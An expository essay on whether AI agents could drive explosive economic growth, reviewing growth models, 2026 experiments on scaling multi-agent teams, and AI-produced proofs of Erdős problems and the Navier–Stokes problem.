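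AI workers could speed up growth because their number can grow with output. Suppose an economy doubles its labour, capital and research effort. Twice the labour and capital would double output even if technology stayed the same. By Bloom and colleagues' ratio, doubling research effort eventually improves technology by about 25%. Together, these multiply output by 2 × 1.25 = 2.5. The economy can then more than double its inputs in the next round, so growth accelerates. Economists say such an economy has increasing returns to scale.

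If land or some other fixed resource limits production, doubling labour and capital will not quite double output. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth still accelerates as long as the doubling raises output by more than about 60%, since 1.6 × 1.25 = 2. Duplication of effort slows the process, but whether growth accelerates depends on the ratio of l to b, not on l alone. In many such models, output becomes infinite within a finite time. Davidson replies that the models would stop applying once the economy reached physical limits, but could still be accurate for a long time before that.

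### Automating production or automating research

In the argument so far, AI workers do both ordinary production and research. Trammell and Korinek consider automating each alone and find that automating production would increase growth far more reliably than automating research.

If machines can do all the work of production, including building more machines, growth rises sharply even if technology advances at today's pace. Natural resources would limit the increase, but perhaps not by much, since less than 5% of income currently goes to them. If their share is 5% after full automation, nearly all the rest goes to the owners of machines, and technology improves by 1% a year, output grows by about 20% a year. That compares with about 1.5% in an economy where a third of income goes to capital and the amount of labour is fixed. With no resource limit, growth would keep accelerating, because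 each generation of machines could build its successors faster.

If AI does all the research but people still do the rest of the work, a doubling of technology roughly doubles output and the budget for AI researchers. But it also makes new ideas harder to find. With l at 0.5 and b at 1.5, the larger budget increases the pace of research by a factor of 1.4, while the greater difficulty reduces it by a factor of 2.8. The growth rate of technology therefore halves, and growth fades out unless the human population grows. If the population grows by 1% a year, automating research raises the long-run growth rate of technology only from about 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

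Before that slowdown, research could be very fast. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers if software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and the computing power of these chips has been doubling about every ten months. Computing equipment still accounts for less than 2% of American output, so companies could expand research a great deal before they ran short of people to build the chips. AI researchers might also learn to automate production, which would cause the faster growth in the first case.

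Several other assumptions could change the result for research. Some fields have shown much better returns than the economy as a whole. Trammell and Korinek's rough figure for the ratio of l to b is 5 in semiconductors, compared with one third overall. If AI research had returns like that, growth could accelerate even with people doing all the other work. But if experiments have to be done in sequence, there may be a maximum pace, however many researchers there are. Faster invention can also discourage investment, because a company earns less from a new product if a competitor replaces it sooner.

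*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) models research as the combination of existing ideas, some closely related and others far apart. In its simulation, automation at first speeds up the growth of knowledge. But researchers who use more AI also combine ideas that are closer together, and past a certain level of automation, the harm from this narrowing outweighs the benefits. Because the simulation uses chosen formulas rather than data on actual laboratories, it shows only that automating more research need not always produce faster progress.

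### How strong are the objections?

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections to explosive growth and consider none of them decisive. Regulation could slow AI down, but they think it is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because restrictions would have to hold across much of the world for decades despite strong commercial and military incentives. They also think it very unlikely that the difficulty of research will prevent explosive growth, because in their model cheap AI workers are enough to produce it even if technology stays fixed.

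They take shortages of physical inputs more seriously, though they still think this objection is unlikely to succeed. Even if output needed land and energy in fixed proportions, they estimate that the world could expand production about a hundredfold, enough for 17 years of growth at 30%. The time it takes to build factories and power stations may be a tighter limit. China grew about 10% a year while catching up with richer countries, and about 15% in its best years. Explosive growth would require twice that best rate, without China's advantage of copying technology that already existed elsewhere.

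Erdil and Besiroglu also discuss an objection that applies to having more workers rather than more capable ones. If the human population doubled, output might double too, but the average person would be no richer. AI workers don't eat or need housing, so people would receive what the AIs produce, and for output to grow tenfold, each person would have to consume ten times as much. People might not value more of the same goods that much. A patient with one doctor, for example, gains something from a second opinion but little from a tenth.

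Erdil and Besiroglu see some truth in this, especially if AI does little to speed up research. They reply that in most countries, raising everyone to the living standard of the richest residents would increase output enormously without any new technology. This reply is convincing for much of the world, where many people still lack good housing and medical care. People who already have most of what existing technology can offer would gain more from better treatments than from additional doctors, so the reply is less convincing for them.

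Erdil and Besiroglu think the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century are about even. They warn against confidence in that figure because it relies on growth models applied far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. Nothing in the economic data confirms the models yet either. Trammell and Korinek find that growth isn't rising and that capital and labour still behave as complements. The formulas here also assume AI can do all work, so they leave out tasks that resist automation and could limit total output.

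The case for a large one-time increase in output is stronger than the case for accelerating growth. A one-time increase requires only that AI workers are cheap and can do most jobs, and that capital can expand to equip them. Accelerating growth also requires that returns to research not fall too much as technology advances far beyond today's level, and no one can measure those returns in advance.

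### Workers in interchangeable units

All these models measure labour in interchangeable units. An agent that does a hundredth of an ordinary employee's work counts as a hundredth of a worker, so a million such agents equal 10,000 employees. If an exceptional doctor is worth 500 ordinary ones, she counts as 500 units of labour, and 500 ordinary doctors could take her place. The models cannot represent a patient whom only she can cure. Enough weak workers can always replace a strong one in these models because the production formula adds their labour together, not because of evidence that they can.

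The same is true of R in the equation for ideas, although economists can include researchers' ability in two ways. One is to count a researcher with ten times the ability as ten researchers. Greater ability then leads to duplication just as greater numbers do, so with l at 0.5, making every researcher ten times as able increases the pace only 3.2-fold. The other is to let ability raise d, the productivity of research. The same improvement then increases the pace tenfold, and matching it would take a hundred times as many researchers of the original ability. Numbers are a much poorer substitute for ability in this second version, but enough researchers can still always match the effect of greater ability.

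Evidence about human researchers suggests that ability matters separately from numbers. Trammell and Korinek cite Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that the average ability of researchers has fallen as a larger share of the population has gone into research. Correcting for this raises the ratio of l to b from about one third to three fifths, so some of the apparent decline in research productivity may come from less able researchers rather than harder problems. A company that runs AI researchers could avoid this decline in ability by making more copies of its best model. Trammell and Korinek also suggest that money spent on larger, better-connected AI systems may produce more progress than the same money spent on additional separate ones, because human researchers can exchange ideas only slowly. The growth models can include this as a higher value of l, but they cannot represent a discovery that no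 number of ordinary researchers would make.

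## How much do AI agents gain by working together in large numbers?

The growth models assume that ten agents do ten times the work of one. Ten real agents may do less, because some of their work overlaps and they have to coordinate. In 2026, several research teams measured the shortfall by giving the same task to one agent and then to ten, a hundred or a thousand. Larger groups usually did better, but the improvement was far less than proportional to their size. An earlier study found tasks on which a group did worse than a single agent.

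### From one agent to 1,024

The largest of these experiments, *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), comes from Microsoft Research. It gave agents six hours to rebuild an existing program from scratch. The agents could run the original and read its documentation, but couldn't see its code or use the internet. Hidden tests then measured how much of the original's behaviour the new version reproduced. The experiment used the five hardest of the 200 programs in a benchmark called ProgramBench, including FFmpeg, which processes video, and pandoc, which converts documents.

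Every agent ran the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same instructions, and none was in charge. Each agent announced which part it would take, wrote and tested the code, and merged it into a shared version. It also posted short notes for the others, including on approaches that had failed, then chose another part.

The mean share of tests passed rose from 19.31% with one agent to 28.78% with 128, an average of about 1.4 percentage points each time the number of agents doubled. On pandoc, the only program the researchers tried with 1,024 agents, the share rose from 33.89% with one agent to 55.06% with 1,024, an average of about 2.1 points per doubling.

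| Task and change in number | Percentage points gained | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Five programs, 1 to 8 agents | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Five programs, 8 to 32 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| Five programs, 32 to 128 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| pandoc, 1 to 128 | 17.1 | 2.4 |
| pandoc, 128 to 1,024 | 4.1 | 1.4 |

The agents' total working time rose almost in proportion to their number. It fell slightly short because the researchers started the agents one after another, so the last of the 1,024 began about an hour and three-quarters late. By that schedule, the single agent worked for 6 hours, the group of 128 for about 700 agent-hours and the group of 1,024 for about 4,800. On pandoc, each extra percentage point of tests passed took about 40 agent-hours up to 128 agents and about 1,000 beyond that. The last tests are probably harder than the first, so the share passed doesn't measure output, but a company paying for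 the agents would still notice the difference in agent-hours.

Larger groups also reached the same score sooner. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the half-hour check, 32 agents by the one-hour check and 8 agents by the 90-minute check. The single agent needed more than two hours, but it used less than 6 agent-hours of work, while the group of 8 used between 8 and 12 and the group of 32 between 12 and 28. The extra work may be worthwhile for a company that needs results quickly.

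The agents worked out for themselves how to cooperate. In groups of 128, they chose reviewers with experience in the relevant code, and among the 1,024 agents, some specialised in merging others' work. But Zhan and colleagues did not test what 128 agents would have achieved by working separately, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from cooperation. They also report no repeated runs, so some of the unevenness in the table may be due to chance.

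### Why separate attempts stop helping

The simplest way to use many agents is to let each one attempt the whole task alone and keep the best result. Researchers call this best-of-N. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, use a standard statistical result to work out what it should achieve. If the attempts are independent and their scores follow a bell curve, then

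expected best of N attempts ≈ μ + σ √(2 ln N)

Here μ is the mean score of one attempt, σ is the standard deviation (how widely scores vary around the mean) and ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm grows slowly, and its square root grows even more slowly. The formula gives values that are somewhat too high when N is small, so this table uses exact values. They are for an invented task on which agents score 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 10.

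| Attempts | Standard deviations above the mean | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 65 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 82 |

The first nine extra attempts add 15 points, the next 90 add 10, and the next 900 add 7. If every agent scored 50, extra attempts would add nothing. Best-of-N therefore helps inconsistent agents more than consistent ones.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 12 tasks, ranging from writing fast code for AI chips to proving theorems in a form that a computer can check. Agents had 12 hours for every task but one. With Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model with 27 billion parameters, 50 separate agents achieved between 81% and 100% of the improvement that 100 did.

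Giving each agent more time helped even less. On a task that involved classifying the nodes of a network, the average score was 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. The better of two agents that each worked for six hours, also twelve agent-hours in total, scored 57.6.

### Ten teams of ten

Agents can also share what they find. Wang and colleagues formed teams whose members all worked on the same task in separate workspaces and could post results on a forum. This raised the average score, because agents could build on their teammates' discoveries and avoid approaches that teammates had found useless. But 100 agents split into teams of ten provide only ten attempts to choose from.

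Using a team of agents can be worthwhile. On the network task, a single agent scored 52.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 11.8, while a team of ten averaged 79.0, with a standard deviation of 8.5.

| Use of 100 agents | Calculation | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate agents, keep the best | 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 | 81.7 | 81.5 |
| Ten teams of ten, keep the best | 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 | 92.1 | 95.1 |

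The ten teams lose about one standard deviation by having fewer attempts, but their average score is more than two standard deviations higher. A single team of 100 would have only one attempt, so its expected score would be its average, with no better result to choose if it did badly.

A team of 100 could still win if its average were high enough, but averages did not keep rising with team size. On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried teams this large, the average was lower with 100 agents than with 64. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 on all four, by 8% to 30%. The likely reason is that agents copy each other. In one team of nine, six of the other eight members resubmitted a colleague's new solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads a good idea quickly, but in a large team it can leave no one looking for a better one.

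This evidence is limited because the researchers tested each large team size only one to five times, and members of the largest teams could not see the full list of forum posts. The best size also varied, since two teams of 50 both got perfect scores on the network task.

Ten teams of ten also beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, scoring 27% higher on average. More than half of that advantage comes from one task, a mathematical proof on which the best team scored 54.8 and the best separate agent scored 19.0. Without that task, the average advantage is about 12%.

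Zhan and colleagues' 1,024 agents avoided the decline seen in these teams of 100, probably because they divided the work. An agent writing pandoc's table reader makes progress while another writes the footnote reader, and it could not finish its own part by copying the other's work. Wang and colleagues' agents, by contrast, were mostly searching for the same thing. A very large group is more useful when the task has enough separate parts to occupy it.

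When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager agent that assigned work and collected reports, teams scored lower than both the forum teams and the separate agents on the three tasks compared. The workers had to wait for the manager and could learn from one another only through it.

### Many small-model agents or a few from a frontier model

The same study includes one of the most direct tests of whether more agents can replace more capable ones. A 12-hour run of one small-model agent cost about $18 in chip time, so a team of ten cost roughly $180, about as much as one or two agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. Wang and colleagues compared what each model achieved for the price of five GPT-5.6 Sol agents, using the eight tasks with enough runs.

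Teams of the small model beat the frontier model on four of the eight tasks: the mathematical proof, the network task, a geophysics problem and choosing which data to label for training. They won on the proof by 52.0 to 47.9, although a single frontier agent beat a single team. The frontier model won on locating a source of groundwater pollution, placing advertisements, balancing the load between chips and one of the chip-programming tasks. If the small model's cost is measured by what its tokens would sell for instead of by chip time, it matches or beats the frontier model on six of the eight.

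The formula explains much of this result. On several tasks, the frontier model scored high but its scores varied little from run to run, so more runs added little. The small model's teams had more varied scores, and each additional team was another chance of a very good result.

Running many separate agents and keeping the best result only works if something can identify that result. Each of the 12 tasks has a program that scores solutions. On the network task, picking one of the 100 separate agents' results at random would give an average score of 52 instead of 81.5. A person can sometimes do the scoring, but reading a hundred legal opinions to find the best one may take longer than writing a good one.

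Teams also seem to help less as the model improves. Wang and colleagues repeated eight of the tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model than Qwen3.8-27B. Teams still clearly beat separate agents on two tasks, and their lead on a third shrank to 2% at 100 agents. On the mathematical proof, where teams had nearly tripled the smaller model's best score, they scored slightly lower than separate agents. The two methods tied on the other four tasks, in one case because both reached the maximum score. The stronger model therefore achieved without cooperation most of what cooperation had added for the weaker one, except on tasks that were still hard for it.

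### When a group does worse than one agent

So far, more agents have meant more total work. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked instead what happens when a group shares the budget of a single agent. They tested 260 combinations of nine models, six benchmarks and five arrangements. One arrangement was a single agent, and in the other four, several agents worked separately, debated as equals, reported to a coordinator, or reported to a coordinator while also talking among themselves.

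Across all results, groups did 0.3% worse on average than single agents, but the difference varied greatly between tasks. The last two columns of the table show the change relative to the single agent's score.

| Task | Single agent's score | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
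| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

In the financial tasks, one agent could read the news about a merger while another read the regulatory filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. A coordinator then combined their findings. The Minecraft tasks had no parts that agents could work on separately. To build a wall, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall, and each step depends on the one before. The groups assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the supplies, which every agent could already see, and used their budget on messages about these jobs.

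Kim and colleagues also report that groups tend to do worse than a single agent once that agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. A good agent has less to gain from help, while the overhead of coordinating stays the same. The table supports this only loosely, since groups gained almost nothing on command-line tasks, where the single agent is well below the threshold, and still gained a little on office tasks, where it is above. The effect is clear in the basic statistical analysis (p = 0.004), but the researchers call it a tendency rather than a confirmed effect after allowing for having only six benchmarks and testing 19 relationships at once.

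Cemri and colleagues, whose classification Kim and colleagues use, list 14 ways that groups of agents can fail and sort them into poor specification of the task, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the results. Coordination adds errors, such as misread messages and two agents taking the same job. These errors made up 1.8% of cases with a coordinator but 12.4% in the most complicated arrangement. A coordinator can also catch mistakes, and having one cut the rate at which agents forgot something already established by about two-thirds. Agents working separately forgot as often as a single agent did.

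The study's token budgets were about 4,800 per attempt, far below the 100,000 or more that GPT-5 typically needed for work that takes a person an hour. Most groups had three or four members, and the largest had nine. Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns agents take grows faster than the size of the group, and suggest that this may limit much larger groups. Zhan and colleagues' agents didn't run into this limit, but each had a full budget and could ignore most of the others' messages. The results can therefore help with dividing a small budget, but they are weak evidence of what a company gains by adding to a large one.

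### A fixed budget: one stronger agent or many weaker ones

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) presents a model meant to predict when dividing a budget among agents improves results. In the main part of the model, agents answer a yes-or-no question and the majority decides. The owner can spend the whole budget on one agent, which then thinks for longer, or share it among many agents that each think briefly.

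Two problems weaken the majority. Agents that run the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and the model represents this with a number ρ, the probability that all the voters in a group simply give the same answer. Messages also lose information, and γ is the fraction of an agent's lead over a coin toss that survives being passed on. When agents vote in groups of five, and the group's lead is still small, each round of voting multiplies that lead by

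α = γ (ρ + (1 − ρ) × 1.875)

The 1.875 is what five independent voters with perfect communication would achieve. If α is above 1, further rounds of voting make the group more accurate, up to a limit, but if α is below 1, they make it less accurate, until its answer is no better than a coin toss. The "phase transition" in the paper's title is this sudden change at α = 1.

Suppose each agent is right 55% of the time. In one setup, five agents vote once. In another, 25 agents vote in five groups of five, and a second vote then decides among the groups' answers.

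| Assumptions | α | 5 agents | 25 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, perfect messages | 1.88 | 59% right | 67% right |
| ρ = 0.3, γ = 0.9 | 1.45 | 57% | 60% |
| ρ = 0.8, γ = 0.8 | 0.94 | 54.7% | 54.4% |

The alternative is one agent with 25 times the compute. In the model, its lead over a coin toss grows in proportion to compute raised to a power β, which depends on the AI model and the task. If β is 0.2, the lead grows from 5 percentage points to 9.5, so the agent is right 59.5% of the time, slightly less often than the 25 agents in the middle row. If β is 0.3, it is right 63% of the time, more often than the 25 agents. This comparison leaves out the resources agents use to exchange messages, and counting them would favour the single agent. In general, while the lead is small, a large enough group is right more often than a single agent with the same total compute if ln α ÷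 ln 5 is greater than β. For the middle row, ln α ÷ ln 5 is 0.23.

An owner could avoid several rounds of voting by sending every answer to one agent, but only if the group is small enough for that agent to read them all. With a context window of 272,000 tokens, the limit in Zhan and colleagues' experiment, it could read at most 272 reports of 1,000 tokens each. Larger groups need layers of agents, and each layer can lose information.

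Shared mistakes also limit how much a group gains by averaging its agents' estimates of a quantity. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of 0.3, averaging ten estimates reduces the squared error to 37% of a single agent's, and adding more agents can't reduce it below 30%. Using different models, or agents with access to different evidence, would help more than adding copies.

Liu and colleagues tested their predictions in simulations that share the model's assumptions, so it is uncertain whether real agents behave this way. Majority voting is also a weak way to use a group when someone can check the answer. A vote among 25 agents can give the wrong answer even if 12 are right, whereas a reliable checker needs only one to be right. The model therefore applies best to judgements that nobody can verify at the time, such as whether a company should enter a new market. For such questions,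 it predicts little advantage from having a large number of similar agents.

### Agents trained to cooperate

As far as the studies report, the agents in these experiments had no special training for group work. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organisation. One agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, all of which run the same model. During training, every agent received the same reward for the group's result, and a time limit encouraged them to work in parallel.

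The trained model's score on a set of advanced mathematical proofs rose from 23.8% to 39.0% with eight specialists. The organisation beat the single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, but by only 3.6 percentage points on average, and it did not help with coding. Two other models without this training scored lower on 12 of the 16 when Zarov and colleagues put them in the same kind of organisation. Coordination therefore seems to be partly a skill that models can learn. If so, greater capability could increase what each additional agent contributes, instead of only reducing the need for more agents.

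Most of the organisation's advantage, however, came from doing more work. A single agent allowed to write as many tokens as the whole organisation recovered about four-fifths of the gain. Eight separate agents, with a way of selecting the best answer, also achieved similar average scores. Adding agents mainly saved time. The researchers estimate that the organisation finished in about a third of the time the single agent needed and just over half the time the separate agents needed.

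Zarov and colleagues note that OpenAI used around 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced its final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem. One success can't show how many of those agents the proof needed.

### Where larger numbers pay

More agents are most likely to help with work that divides into many parts, such as rebuilding a large program or searching separate sets of documents, because each agent can do something the others have not. Each additional agent still helps less as the group grows, since the parts have to fit together and some agents duplicate others' work.

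Using more agents can also help when a task can't be divided, provided that one good result is enough and somebody can recognise it. If each agent has a 1% chance of finding a solution, and the agents work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with 100 agents and above 99% with 500. But if an agent has no chance of finding a solution, a million copies working separately will fail too. An owner can't tell from a few failed attempts whether an agent's chance is small or zero.

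Cooperating agents can sometimes pass a level that they rarely or never reach alone. On the chip-programming task that the frontier model won, the score was how many times per millisecond a piece of code could run. Small-model agents working separately seemed to get stuck just below 12, and the best of 100 reached 11.8. Teams of ten averaged 13.1, and the best of ten teams reached 16.5. Here, having more agents made up for some of the ability each one lacked, because they could build on one another's partial successes. But the frontier model, working alone, reached 20.2 in one run.

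## What could superhuman agents do that no number of ordinary agents could?

Growth models assume that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli applies this assumption to Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The standard model of research implies that some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli calls implausible.

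The students might still win if there were enough of them, because a few in every million may be as talented as Radford. Copies of one AI model don't have this advantage, since they all have the same abilities.

The objection is stronger for superhuman agents. A mind that had read and understood everything on the internet would approach research from a direction nobody had tried, and might easily make discoveries that look nearly impossible to everyone else. The rate at which human researchers have run out of easy discoveries would then be a poor guide to its progress.

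People who build these models reply that they have data on what happens when the number of researchers grows, but none on researchers more capable than any human. They can also convert gains in ability into an equivalent increase in the number of researchers, one small step at a time. Suppose making researchers slightly more able speeds up progress 1.5-fold, and tripling their number does the same. Six such steps in ability speed up progress about 11-fold (1.5^6), which in the model is equivalent to having 729 times as many researchers (3^6). Modelers can use this figure even if 729 average researchers could never do what one exceptional researcher does, because it only represents how much faster progress becomes.

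The translation assumes that each step in ability adds as much as the one before. The model underestimates superhuman agents if later steps allow discoveries that nobody else could make, and overestimates them if greater ability brings diminishing returns. Data on ordinary researchers can't show which is true.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and N agents try independently, then

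chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

| Chance per attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 1 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

A company with a million agents can expect to solve many problems that each agent would solve only once in a million attempts. A company with a hundred agents can't expect this, so it would do better to look for an agent that is more likely to succeed on each attempt.

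A more capable agent is more likely to succeed on each attempt, sometimes far more likely. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and one wrong step ruins it. An agent that gets each step right half the time succeeds about once in a million attempts, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in about 12% of attempts. The better agent needs six attempts to have more than an even chance of a proof, and the weaker one needs over 700,000.

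This advantage nearly disappears if someone can check each step before the agent goes on. The weaker agent then needs two tries per step on average, or 40 for the whole proof, while the better agent needs about 22. So weak agents can replace strong ones even on long tasks, if they can tell along the way whether they are making progress.

Somebody still has to recognise the right answer, and even rare checking errors add up over many attempts. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one in every thousand bad proofs. A million attempts by the weaker agent would produce about one correct proof and 1,000 bad ones that pass the check. A thousand attempts by the better agent would produce about 120 correct proofs and one bad one that passes. Mathematicians can largely avoid this problem with Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

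### Sixty-eight open problems

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them from the 652 still open. Each was a problem whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person found it. An agent had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, without internet access. It had one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

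A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Sol's tokens cost about half as much as Astra's, but having about twice as many for the same budget did not make up for the difference in capability.

Adamczewski and Bloom then made more attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
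|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original test, and raised the number of solved problems from two to five. Repetition helped with problems 548 and 571, where a single attempt would probably have failed. On problems 74 and 126, it only produced more proofs.

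The 172 failures are harder to interpret. If all 56 problems had the same chance of success per attempt, a chance above about 1.7% would be unlikely to produce that many failures in a row. But a 1% chance would be consistent with them, and a hundred attempts at each problem would then solve about 35 of the 56, at a cost of $5.6 million if each attempt cost $1,000. If the chance were one in a million, the same number of attempts would almost certainly solve none of them.

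The results also don't show that a large number of weaker agents would have failed where Astra succeeded. Adamczewski and Bloom made the extra attempts only with Astra, so each weaker model had a single try at problem 74. Some of Astra's lead may also come from skill at writing Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes another Erdős problem, for which an OpenAI model wrote an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a known result that the 18-page proof could cite.

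Astra solved Problem 1 after many human attempts had failed. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections add up to the same total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős asked in 1931 whether the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Mathematicians had found sets in which the largest number was about 22% of 2^n. Astra proved that the answer is no, because the fraction can be made as small as one likes if n is large enough.

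This doesn't prove that the idea was beyond human mathematicians. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a small change to known methods sometimes solves even a famous problem, and that experts will need time to judge how much in these proofs is new. On problem 74, Erdős and his colleagues had suspected the opposite of what Astra proved, so people may have spent their effort looking for an example that doesn't exist.

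Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. AI could therefore solve several problems that Astra had failed to solve in August, but the count doesn't show how much of the improvement came from more capable models and how much from more attempts.

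### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether these equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a fluid can do this if a smooth outside force acts on it, which the official statement of the problem allows.

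About 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that found the proof. They finished 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. Work on the problem used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens. OpenAI told reporters that solving the problem cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, one agent would have needed about 100 years to do as much. Finishing in days therefore required many agents. It is less clear whether finding a proof at all did, because OpenAI reported no run by a single agent for comparison. Zarov and colleagues compared a single agent with groups much smaller than OpenAI's and found that most of the groups' advantage came from doing more work.

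A related result needed far fewer agents. The Euler equations describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that slows a flow. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that these equations can also break down, in this case without any outside force. One agent could have done that much work in about seven months.

The agents also ran an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than Astra, and OpenAI switched them to a further-trained version during the project. Staff helped to direct them. After the Euler result, staff moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. They also encouraged groups to try different approaches and used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to pass the most useful findings from one group to another. The success therefore doesn't show what 10,000 agents running an older model would have achieved.

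A computer has verified the theorem, but experts have not finished reviewing the written proof. Astra spent another 17 hours writing and checking a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but find that the code's argument differs from the one in OpenAI's paper. For example, the paper claims an estimate that requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result requires five. The Lean check therefore gives no assurance that the written argument is correct.

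Hansen doubts that the mismatch is fatal, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI suggests its models may have found two different proofs. The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" but promised a "deliberately unhurried" review, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports. The institute's rules require a solution to have been published for at least two years and to be generally accepted.

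### How much credit the number deserves

Noam Brown, who works on groups of agents at OpenAI, attributes at most 10% of the Navier–Stokes breakthrough to the use of 10,000 agents, according to a Chinese account of an interview with him (程, 2026, *OpenAI推理之父最新访谈！数学只是多智能体时代的开胃菜*). The low figure is more believable because Brown has no obvious reason to play down his own field.

The 10% is still a judgement rather than a measurement, and it is hard to say what it means. Suppose ten agents running the new model would have failed to produce the proof, and so would 10,000 running an older one. Then the proof required both many agents and a more capable model, and there is no natural way to divide the credit between them.

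In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Ramez Naam reaches a similar conclusion from experiments with groups of agents. He argues that more agents solve problems faster, but that their gains on harder problems diminish very quickly and may level off. He acknowledges having less data than he would like, and his estimates for a billion agents extrapolate far beyond any experiment.

Better training could change this, because cooperation seems to be partly a skill that models can learn. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI now trains some models in environments with other agents and gives them tools for sending messages.

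For part of another Millennium problem, more researchers might have been enough. Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces, and half of the problem is to show that it has a sound mathematical basis. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had done this, and on 10 November a committee of five physicists accepted the result. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, believes that "ten Balabans" would have finished the work by the 1990s.

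Witten sees no such starting point for the other half of the problem, which is to show that the theory predicts no massless particles, and he guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". Somebody still has to find a method for that half, whereas the first half already had a promising one, and several people could have shared the long and difficult work that remained. But even for the first half, Witten was imagining ten people of Balaban's ability, which is asking for much more than ten ordinary mathematicians.

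### Whether greater intelligence keeps helping

Superhuman agents would matter less if intelligence soon brought diminishing returns. On his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith considers this possibility to explain why everyday life has changed so little even though AI can now solve famous mathematical problems. He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who sees intelligence as efficiency in turning information into results. This efficiency has a maximum, and Chollet suspects that people with good tools are already close to it.

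A shortage of information may also limit what superhuman agents can do, since no reasoner can extract more from data than the data contain. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections, because the results depend too much on chance and human forecasters may already be near the best possible accuracy.

In chaotic systems, even much better data extend forecasts only a little. Suppose small errors in a forecast double every day. Measurements a thousand times as precise would then extend the forecast by about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. An agent that reasoned perfectly from the same measurements would face the same limit.

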